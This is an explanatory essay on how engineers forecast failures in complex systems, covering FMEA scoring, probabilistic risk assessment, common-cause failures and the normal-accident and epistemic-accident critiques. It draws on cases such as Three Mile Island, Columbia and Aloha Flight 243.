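# Forecasting failure in complex engineering systems: how often predictions are right, and how confident to be

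## What a failure forecast contains and how engineers make one

Failure forecasting means stating in advance how an engineered system could stop doing its job, and how likely each kind of failure is. Engineers forecast failures in aircraft, power stations, cars and medical equipment, usually so they can change the design or add a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. The formal version dates from 1949, when the US military published a procedure for predicting and ranking failures before a design was complete. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) calls this a substantial shift, because engineers had previously concentrated on testing finished designs and dealing with whatever failed.

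A failure mode is a way a part, process or system can stop doing what it should. A smoke alarm has at least two, staying silent during a fire and going off when someone burns toast. The term describes what happens, not why. The US Department of Energy (1993) gives the example of a pump that fails to run. A burnt-out motor would be a cause of that failure mode, and a flooded basement might be an effect.

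A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on many interactions among its parts, people and surroundings, so studying each part separately does not reveal how the whole behaves. In motorway traffic, for example, a jam can form even when every car is in good order and every driver is competent, and inspecting the cars would not reveal that it was coming. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a power grid. Substations in separate regions operate independently, but when one shuts down, its load moves to its neighbours, which then overload and fail too.

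### The parts of a forecast and the ways it can be wrong

A full forecast lists what can go wrong and gives a mechanism and a probability for each item. For the smoke alarm, the list would include "stays silent in a fire". The mechanism might be that the battery runs flat while the house is empty, so nobody hears the warning chirp. The probability might be one in fifty per year. A team can get any one of these parts wrong and still get the others right.

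The most obvious error is to leave a possible failure out of the analysis. Gilmore and Rowbottom describe an example from lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021). The team listed several ways staff could get a patient's imaging wrong, but did not list forgetting to take the image at all, which happened twice. Gilmore and Rowbottom attribute this gap to a discussion that focused on wrong actions and overlooked omissions and delays.

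A team can also list a failure and then dismiss it as too unlikely or too mild to act on. The effect on the person who suffers the accident is the same as if the team had never listed the failure, since nobody had prepared for it. But improving the forecast takes a wider search if the team missed the failure, and better judgement of likelihood and severity if the team dismissed it.

A team can also list the right failure but have the wrong mechanism in mind. The radiotherapy team listed "oncologist outlines target incorrectly" (the target is the tissue to irradiate) and was thinking of a gross error, which a colleague would probably notice. A subtle error does less harm, but it happens more often and is harder to notice. The team's risk score of 120 was based on the gross error, and rescoring for the subtle error gave 240.

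Misjudged probability is harder to show because the forecast must be compared with a count of real events. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tried this with two hospital teams that had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams expected most of the failures they had listed to recur at least once a month. Staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected a recurrence about once a year. Staff do not report every incident, so under-reporting may explain some of the gap.

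The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the team spends effort guarding against a failure that would never have happened. False alarms are very hard to prove, because a listed failure that never occurs may have been impossible, merely rare, or prevented by the safeguard.

A forecast can be judged by its coverage and its calibration. Coverage is the share of later failures that the team had listed beforehand. If a plant suffers twenty failures and fifteen were on the list, coverage is 75%. The radiotherapy list had an entry for 25 of the 38 incidents in the centre's own records. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a team is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the failures it gave a 1-in-100 chance per year will happen in a given year. If ten in a hundred happen, the team has understated the danger tenfold.

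Both measures have a weakness. Vague entries inflate coverage, because an entry like "something breaks" would cover any failure without helping engineers prevent it. The radiotherapy team used a single entry for "planner produces undeliverable plan", though several distinct mistakes could produce one. Gilmore and Rowbottom note that teams analysing radiosurgery, a single type of treatment, have listed between 86 and 409 failure modes. Calibration applies only to listed failures, so a team could judge the odds of all fifty failures on its list perfectly and still lose the plant to a failure it hadn't listed.

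### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard way to build the list. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that three-quarters of the 62 analyses it covered used FMEA.

The work starts with a team and a process map, which is a chart of every step in the process. At the British centre, the team had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers, and their map had 20 steps, from the first request for treatment to the last session. An FMEA of a machine replaces the process map with a breakdown of the machine into components and a note of what each should do.

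The team then asks how each step could go wrong. The *TG100 Implementation Guide*, a short how-to from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), uses the example of importing a patient's scans into the planning software. Staff could import another patient's scans, the wrong kind of scan, or a corrupt file. Those are three failure modes for one small step, so the lists can get long. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets the aim of identifying all modes of failure within a design, but Perreault and colleagues argue that this is often practically impossible even in moderately sophisticated products.

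Engineers record a cause and an effect for each failure mode. For example, someone picks the wrong name from a menu, and the radiation goes to the wrong place. Many worksheets separate the local effect from the final one. In an example from Perreault and colleagues, a circuit board fails to send a signal. The local effect is that a monitoring program does not start, and the final effect is that the user sees no warning.

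Engineers then give each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the final effect would be. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to arise. Detectability (D) is the chance that nobody will catch the failure in time so, despite the name, a 10 means that it is very hard to detect.

People disagree a good deal about these scores. The facilitator at the British centre drafted 34 failure modes, and the members scored them separately. On half of them, the members' scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points. Often one person had pictured a rare disaster and another a frequent nuisance under the same heading. In a two-hour meeting they agreed on scores, removed two entries and added four, which left 36. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time.

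Finally, the team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), S × O × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team sorts the list by RPN and looks for remedies for the entries above a cutoff. There is no agreed cutoff. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that some teams set it below 100, some set it at 150 or higher, and others took the top ten entries or the top fifth. After choosing a remedy, the team scores the entry again. A remedy seldom lowers severity, because the severity score assumes that the failure has happened, so the reduction in RPN usually has to come from the occurrence and detectability scores. In a sample row from Perreault and colleagues, the RPN falls from 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 to 10 × 1 × 1 = 10.

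A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what designers intend each part of the system to do, rather than how it can fail. The team applies a fixed set of guide words to each intention to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. The guide words in *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), include "No", "More", "Less" and "Reverse". Engineers also use fault trees, which trace one unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which they use to look for unsafe control actions.

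### The flaw in the risk priority number

Six of the rows that Gilmore and Rowbottom published show what the multiplication does.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient coached to control breathing when not needed | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Dose check fail overridden | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
| Patient positioned less than 5 mm off target | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |
| Patient not suitable for radiotherapy | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
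| Error in the dose check itself | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

Treating the wrong patient has the highest possible severity but ranks 31st of 36, while an unnecessary course of breathing instruction ranks first. Gilmore and Rowbottom worry that a team working down such a list would never reach the catastrophic failures.

The low rank makes some sense, since the team thought this mistake both rare and easy to catch, but the numbers 360 and 40 are not measurements of anything. On the team's scale, each occurrence and detectability score stands for a rough percentage. An occurrence of 4 means about one case in 1,000, and a detectability of 10 means that more than a fifth of the errors get through. By those figures, an overridden dose check goes uncaught in at least one case in 5,000. The same calculation for the wrong patient gives one in 2.5 million. The first error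 is therefore at least 500 times as likely to go uncaught as the second, but its RPN is only nine times as high.

Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distances between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since they don't show how far apart the runners were. As Shebl and colleagues explain, a 4 on such a scale is higher than a 2, but not twice as much. Real quantities can be multiplied, so the probability of a failure, times the chance of missing it, times the cost of the harm, gives an expected loss. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works with probabilities of this kind.

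Renumbering the scale shows the flaw. The team's judgements don't depend on the scores starting at 1, so the scale could equally run from 0 to 9, with every score reduced by one. The score for an error in the dose check itself then goes from 9 × 1 × 10 = 90 to 8 × 0 × 9 = 0, and the score for the wrong patient goes from 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 to 9 × 1 × 1 = 9. The dose-check error used to rank well above the wrong patient and now ranks below it, even though the team's judgements of both are unchanged.

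*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) describes further problems with the RPN, which Shebl and colleagues work through. Multiplying the three scores can produce only 120 different values, so 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. Very different failures can get the same RPN, as the two rows at 90 in the table do. The effect of changing one score by a point also depends on the other two scores. If severity is 3 and the other scores are both 8, one more point of severity raises the RPN from 192 to 256. If severity is 8 and the other scores are 3 and 8, one more point raises it from 192 to only 216.

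Practitioners know about this problem. AAPM advises teams to sort the list by severity as well as by RPN, and tells them not to agonise over a perfect score. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to write the renumbered scores side by side as a three-digit code, severity first. "Wrong patient" becomes 911 and moves into the top four. But any failure with the top severity score then outranks every failure one severity point below it, however rare the more severe failure is.

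The car industry introduced another alternative in 2019, a look-up table called Action Priority that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compares this table with the RPN plus a severity threshold, using the scores nine physicists in Ontario gave to 63 failure modes. The RPN and threshold flagged 30 failure modes as high-risk, and the table flagged seven of those 30. The researchers had no incident records to check against, so nobody yet knows whether the other 23 are safe to drop.

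Teams use an RPN to decide what to discuss first. It is not a probability, and later accident counts could not show whether an RPN of 360 was right. Where the scale ties each rank to a percentage, a team can check the occurrence and detectability scores separately against records of how often the failure arose and how often it went undetected.

### Three views of how far prediction can succeed

Engineers and safety researchers disagree about how much failure forecasting can achieve. Some think a team that searches systematically, with good data and early enough in the design, can foresee most of the failures that matter and estimate useful probabilities for them. Others think complex systems will always produce some failures that no team could have foreseen, because the combinations that cause them are too numerous to list. A third group thinks engineers learn how a system fails mainly by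 running it, and so should test early, repair what breaks and build in margins for whatever they have missed.

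## The case for systematic prediction

The most optimistic of these views comes from engineers who practise probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the use of fault trees, accident sequences and failure data to estimate the probability of an accident. There have been too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their probability by counting them. But pumps, valves and operators fail fairly often, and power companies record these failures. PRA engineers think most accidents are combinations of such ordinary failures. If so, a team that knows the parts and how they connect can work out combinations that nobody has seen yet.

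They also think that a fixed structure reveals dangers that experienced people miss, and that ranking dangers is useful even when the probabilities are rough. George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who sat on a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defends both claims in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He argues that analysts do this work to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most, "not to produce a set of numbers".

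PRA is now routine in nuclear power. As Koivisto notes in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2025), Finland's regulator requires a PRA for every power reactor. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all its regulatory work, to complement the older safety rules.

### A fault tree for two pumps

Engineers call the unwanted event in a fault tree the top event, and work down from it to its causes. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. The top event is "no cooling water". Both pumps must fail for that to happen, so the engineer draws an AND gate under the top event and puts "pump A fails" and "pump B fails" beneath it. Engineers use an OR gate when any one of several events would be enough. If both pumps drew from the same tank, "tank is empty" would join the tree through an OR gate. The engineer keeps dividing events into simpler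 ones until there are failure records for them.

The next step is to list the cut sets, which are the combinations of failures that produce the top event (Williams and Clark, 2019, *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*). The two-pump tree has only one cut set, in which both pumps fail. Engineers can solve a tree this small by hand, but they use software for large ones.

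The next step is to calculate probabilities. If each pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Two pumps fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other will fail. Real pumps often come from the same factory, stand in the same room and have their oil changed by the same person. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a flood in the pump room, disables several parts that were assumed to fail independently.

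The beta-factor model deals with this by adding one number, the share of each pump's failures that come from a shared cause and disable both pumps. Suppose that share is 10%. Each pump's 0.01 probability of failure splits into 0.009 for failures of its own and 0.001 for shared ones. The tree gains an OR gate, because the water now stops if the shared cause occurs or if the two pumps fail separately. The probability is about 0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.00108, eleven times the first answer.

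The calculation also helps engineers choose between designs. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would make the system a hundred times safer. If a shared cause can disable all three, the third pump only lowers the probability of system failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Keeping two pumps and halving the share of common-cause failures, perhaps by moving one pump to another room, lowers it to 0.00059, so separating the pumps is a better use of money than buying a third.

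That conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate beta factor. The shared cause contributes more as long as it accounts for more than about 1% of pump failures, so an engineer who guessed 10% when the true figure was 5% or 20% would still rank the two dangers correctly. This is the main reason PRA engineers trust rankings more than absolute numbers. The ranking also avoids the flaw in the risk priority number, because the engineer multiplies real probabilities.

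### From one tree to a whole plant

A full PRA joins many such trees together. As Apostolakis describes the process, the analysts first decide which outcomes they are worried about, such as a damaged reactor core or the loss of a crew. For each outcome they list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to it if unchecked. They then trace the accident sequences with an event tree, which starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree gives the probability that it fails. The analysts take the probabilities from past experience and expert judgement, and finally rank the sequences by how often they expect each one.

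In the pump example, suppose the normal cooling fails once every ten years and the two pumps are the only backup. The plant would then lose all cooling about once in 9,000 years. An analyst who assumed the pumps fail independently would have estimated once in 100,000 years.

Real systems have many more entries. Koivisto describes the backup cooling for a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The analysts used FMEA to find 40 equipment failure modes in 27 components, and a separate human reliability study to find four operator errors. All of these go into one fault tree. Some entries are coarse, such as the single probability that covers both an operator not realising the system is needed and an operator realising it but failing to get the system working.

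### Dangers that the older methods missed

Apostolakis's best example of structured analysis outperforming intuition is a study of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers had already used FMEA to identify 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a critical items list. The later PRA showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle or crew, and two of those were not on the list. It also showed the importance of common-cause failures and of failures that trigger other failures, which Apostolakis thinks traditional methods handle very poorly.

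This is good evidence that a PRA can shorten and correct a list, but weaker evidence that the PRA was right. The 99% came from the PRA's own model, and there was no series of accidents to compare it with.

Another example is a chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah. Analysts found that vapour from the weapons could build up in an airlock leading to the furnace and catch fire, and that this was the main source of risk to workers. The plant was still under construction, so engineers could add a vent to the airlock, and the operators limited how long anything could stay inside. Nobody can show that the fire would have happened, but the danger was specific enough to fix cheaply. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA training course by Siriwardana, recommends using PRA from the beginning of a design.

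### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first PRA of a large technology was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. Nuclear engineers had believed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. As Apostolakis recounts, the analysts estimated one case of core damage per 10,000 to 100,000 years of reactor operation, much more often than expected, and found that many cases would do limited harm outside the plant. They also identified an important route, missed in earlier safety analysis, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building.

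In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but criticized some of the calculations and said the executive summary understated the uncertainty. The NRC accepted the group's findings, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and called the study's peer review inadequate.

Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Until then, regulators had worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking. WASH-1400 had instead identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. According to the NRC's own history, the commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and PRA slowly came back into use.

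WASH-1400 predicted the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but it gave no warning that this plant was about to have one. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments misled the operators about how much water was in the reactor, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Apostolakis uses the term "error of commission" for an action by the crew that makes an accident worse, and more than twenty years after the accident he still listed these errors among the things PRA does not handle well. A regulator who had taken WASH-1400 seriously in 1975 would have had good reason to train operators for small leaks, but could not have learned from the ranking exactly how the operators would go wrong.

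### The space shuttle's heat tiles

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck ranked the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat during re-entry. They published the work in 1994 as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*. Maintaining the tiles between flights took a lot of time, and NASA needed to know which ones deserved the most care.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile would come off because of debris or a poor bond, that neighbouring tiles would follow, that heat would burn through the resulting gap, and that the burn would destroy something vital underneath. About 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so engineers could not have identified them from a temperature chart alone.

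They also looked at where the debris came from. They advised NASA to inspect the bonds of the riskiest tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the external fuel tank and the booster rockets, because pieces of it could break off at launch and hit the tiles. They calculated that better maintenance of this kind could cut the chance of an accident from tile failure by about 70%.

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank of the shuttle *Columbia* 81 seconds after launch and made a hole in a reinforced carbon-carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the source of the debris and the way it could destroy a shuttle, but their ranking covered the heat shield's tiles, not these panels.

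The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found many earlier warnings about debris. On *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, debris hit the shuttle and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The danger was therefore known before the 1990 study, which worked out where debris would do the most harm and directed attention to the foam. Acting on its advice about the foam might also have protected the panels, even though nobody had ranked them. CAIB's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* criticizes shuttle safety staff for often accepting critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

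### The independence objection

PRA engineers get very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones together, but simple multiplication is only correct when the failures are independent. The pump example shows how wrong the result can be when they aren't. Critics argue that failures are often dependent even when engineers have tried to make them independent, and their best evidence comes from software.

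N-version programming adds redundancy to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random test cases.

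Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

The students could make the same mistakes without copying each other. Versions from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, and the students gave similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

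This was one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers and found the same pattern. Working from the same specification, the agents produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points where they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

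Spare versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions with a majority vote, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one. It was higher because voting removed the mistakes that only one version made, but not those that two or more shared.

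PRA engineers reply that they don't have to assume independence, because they can include common causes in the model, as the beta-factor calculation does. They have done so from the start. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* has an appendix on common-cause failures, and Apostolakis counts showing their importance among the study's main achievements. On this view, Knight and Leveson showed what happens when analysts leave out common causes, which is a reason to do PRA properly.

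I find this reply convincing for equipment with a long history.

Engineers can estimate a beta factor from records of pumps failing together. The estimate will include the effect of causes nobody has identified, as long as those causes have made similar pumps fail together before. But someone still has to decide which parts might share a cause. Two identical pumps are an obvious pair, but engineers may not think to link a pump to a control cable that runs through the same basement, and the model will then treat their failures as independent.

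The reply is weaker for new technology, which has no such records. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Apostolakis approves of PRA analysts' reluctance to put failure rates on software, and would protect against software errors with extensive testing and diverse programs. Knight and Leveson's results for diverse programs mean that this protection is also weaker than it looks.

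Williams and Clark show that a fault tree's results can depend heavily on what goes into it. They analysed a fictional but realistic system that supplies water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. A conventional fault tree gave 36 cut sets. When they added unsafe commands from the digital controllers, the number rose to 256, and 100 of these involved no hardware failure at all. More computation on the original tree would not have found the additional 220, because it left out those commands. Williams and Clark didn't estimate probabilities, so the additional cut sets may or may not add much risk.

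### How PRA guidance treats what is missing

PRA engineers know that their models are incomplete, and the NRC has formal advice on what to do about it. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, wrote the current version, which the NRC still listed as the latest revision in August 2026. They separate the randomness of events, such as whether a pump happens to start today, from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The second kind has three sources:

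- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the numbers in the model. The pump's failure probability might be 0.02 and not 0.01.
- **Model uncertainty** concerns the choice of method. Experts might disagree about whether the beta-factor model suits these pumps.
- **Completeness uncertainty** concerns risks that are not in the model. The tree might say nothing about earthquakes.

Analysts have well-developed ways to handle uncertain numbers, such as giving each input a range of plausible values and calculating the range of results. When they are unsure which model to use, they usually choose one and check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. Neither method accounts for accident sequences missing from the analysis, so a narrow range around the final probability is not evidence that the analysis includes every sequence.

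Drouin and colleagues divide gaps in an analysis's completeness into those the analysts know about and those they don't. Analysts can fill a known gap by extending the model, or use a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that it doesn't matter. Suppose the two-pump analysis leaves out earthquakes. The analysts could assume that any strong earthquake would stop all cooling. If strong earthquakes come once in 100,000 years, the omitted risk is less than a tenth of the risk already calculated, and the analysts may accept the omission.

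Some known gaps are much harder to fill. Drouin and colleagues say that PRAs typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how an organisation is run. Apostolakis says the same about safety culture and doubts that analysts will be able to include it for a very long time, if ever. This omission is serious, given what CAIB found at NASA.

Analysts can't make a pessimistic estimate of something they haven't thought of. Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins, to cover unknown gaps, and advise monitoring the plant after a decision so that engineers can correct their mistakes. Apostolakis similarly insists that PRA results should never be the sole basis for a safety decision, and that the traditional requirements for spare equipment and wide margins should stay largely in place.

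How much an incomplete list matters depends on how engineers use it. If a PRA reveals a new danger and they fix it, the plant is usually safer, even if the analysts missed other dangers. But engineers also use PRA to argue that an existing safety requirement contributes almost nothing to safety and can be removed. That argument can fail if the requirement protects against a danger missing from the model. American nuclear regulators were slow to accept this second use. They had WASH-1400 in 1975, but according to Apostolakis they did not issue their first guidance on using PRA to change a plant's safety requirements until 1998.

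## The case that some failures cannot be foreseen

Three Mile Island is also the pessimists' main example. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and later developed its argument in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have an accident that nobody planned for, however careful their designers, managers and operators are. He called this a "normal accident" or "system accident". By "normal" he meant inevitable, though possibly very rare.

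### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), describes two properties that make a system prone to these accidents.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It rises when unrelated parts sit close together or share a supply, and when operators must rely on indirect readings. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a puzzling temperature in the second. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is an example, because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

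In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. The process can't be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and there are few substitutes for anything that runs out or breaks. A university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent lecturer or rearrange its courses without much harm.

Perrow places systems on both scales:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
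| **Tightly coupled** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loosely coupled** | Post office | University |

A dam can fail disastrously, but usually for a reason engineers understand. Many surprises occur in a university, but people there have time to deal with them. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine unexpectedly, and the effects can spread before the operators work out what is wrong.

Adding safety equipment may not help, because every extra part brings new interactions. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give this example and find Perrow's case against backup equipment compelling, though they reject his wider conclusion.

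Perrow sees a similar problem with management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because the response to a fault must be fast and coordinated. But if the system is also complex, the operators closest to the fault need to make the decisions, because they have the best chance of understanding it. He doubts that an organisation can do both at once.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

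*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, in which he counts four failures. Moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water into the cooling system. A backup supply should have taken over, but its valves were shut. A light in the control room showed that they were shut, but a tag hanging from a switch above covered it.

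Pressure in the reactor rose because there was too little cooling, and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open and coolant escaped. The fourth failure was in the valve's indicator light, which led the operators to believe that the valve had closed.

The plant's emergency pumps started forcing water in. The operators saw readings rise in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, even though the core was losing water. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water. Over half the core melted, and according to Perrow, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

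Operators could easily have handled any of the four failures on its own, and three had happened before. An FMEA team could therefore have listed all four and still missed the accident, because no row in the table would have described them together.

### Counting the combinations

A large system has too many combinations of failures for engineers to review them all. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). At a minute per pair, one engineer would need about four working years to review them. The same system has about 166 million triples, which would take nearly 1,400 working years at the same rate, and about 41 billion sets of four. These figures assume that each part can fail in only one way. If each part could fail in three ways, there would be about 4.5 million pairs of failures to review.

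Downer also argues that an accident can be likely even when each way it could happen is very unlikely. Suppose a plant has a billion possible accident sequences, each independent of the others and each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. An analyst could reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the chance that at least one will happen that year is about 63%. Downer concludes that a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, so protecting the plant against a repeat does little to prevent other accidents.

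Both arguments leave out how many of the combinations are dangerous. A blown bulb in the canteen, for example, doesn't make a slow pump any more dangerous. Fifty identical valves doing the same job may need only one analysis. Most harmless combinations never appear in a fault tree, because they don't lead to its top event. If each of the 1,000 parts affects only ten others, there are 5,000 pairs to check, which would take about two weeks.

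Most combinations must be harmless. Suppose each of the 1,000 parts is out of order 0.1% of the time, independently of the rest. Three or more will be out of order at the same time about 8% of the time. If more than a tiny fraction of those combinations caused disasters, large plants would hardly ever run.

These shortcuts work only if engineers know which parts affect each other. They usually learn this from design drawings, and no drawing would have shown a connection between a hanging tag and the light behind it. The counting argument proves that a complete review is impossible, but it can't establish how much an incomplete one will miss, because that depends on how many dangerous connections are absent from the drawings.

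### When the theory is wrong: Aloha Airlines Flight 243

In Perrow's accidents, familiar failures combine in an unfamiliar way. Downer argues that accidents can also happen because engineers hold a false belief, even when they have good reasons for it and nobody has been careless. He calls these epistemic accidents.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane, and everyone else survived.

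Engineers knew that fuselages could crack, but they believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They had also designed the aircraft to survive a crack that inspectors missed. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long.

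On this aircraft, salt water had seeped between the layers of the skin, corroded them and forced them apart. This put more stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but did not think they could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. Many small cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

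A forecast for the 737 could have listed "fuselage cracks" and still badly misjudged their probability, because it would have relied on a mistaken theory of how metal cracks. A second team would probably have made the same mistake, since it would have used the same theory.

More testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Every test differs from real service in some way, such as the age of the metal or the saltiness of the air. Engineers have to use their existing theories to judge which differences matter. Downer draws on the sociology of science to argue that a false belief can look exactly like a true one to the people who hold it.

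The Aloha accident may have been avoidable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called the airline's maintenance programme deficient. Aloha replied that the aircraft met every requirement, and Downer notes that American accident reports conventionally assign blame. But the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that encouraged cracking. More cautious inspections might have found the damage even though the theory was wrong.

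Engineers learn more from an epistemic accident than from one of Perrow's. They learn almost nothing new about valves when one sticks, but from Aloha they learned that they had been wrong about every aircraft built the same way. An epistemic accident is also likely to recur if they don't learn from it, because those other aircraft share the flaw. Downer expects more of these accidents in highly innovative designs, where theory has been tested less against experience. In *Rational Accidents*, he returns to civil aviation because its safety record is much better than his argument would suggest. Airliner designs change slowly, so engineers have had decades of service to find such errors.

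### Why structure may not reveal how a system fails

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook makes a different case against fixed lists of failures. He argues that complex systems always contain many small flaws, each harmless on its own. The mix of flaws shifts as people come and go, equipment changes and staff fix old problems, so a complete list may be incomplete a few months later.

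Cook also argues that new technology often removes frequent small failures and creates rare large ones. For example, a hospital that replaces handwritten prescriptions with a computer system may have fewer misread doses, but one fault can now affect every ward.

Cook offers no data for these propositions, and at least one is too strong. He says a single failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe, but the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner depended on one latch, which Downer describes as a single point of failure. Doors blew open three times, and the third time everyone on board died.

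*Systemantics* (1975), a half-joking book by another physician, John Gall, argues more broadly that people can't ordinarily tell from a complex system's structure how it will fail. Gall thinks they usually discover the important variables by accident. This is also too strong as a general rule, because Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck identified the shuttle's most dangerous tiles largely from their location and what lay beneath them.

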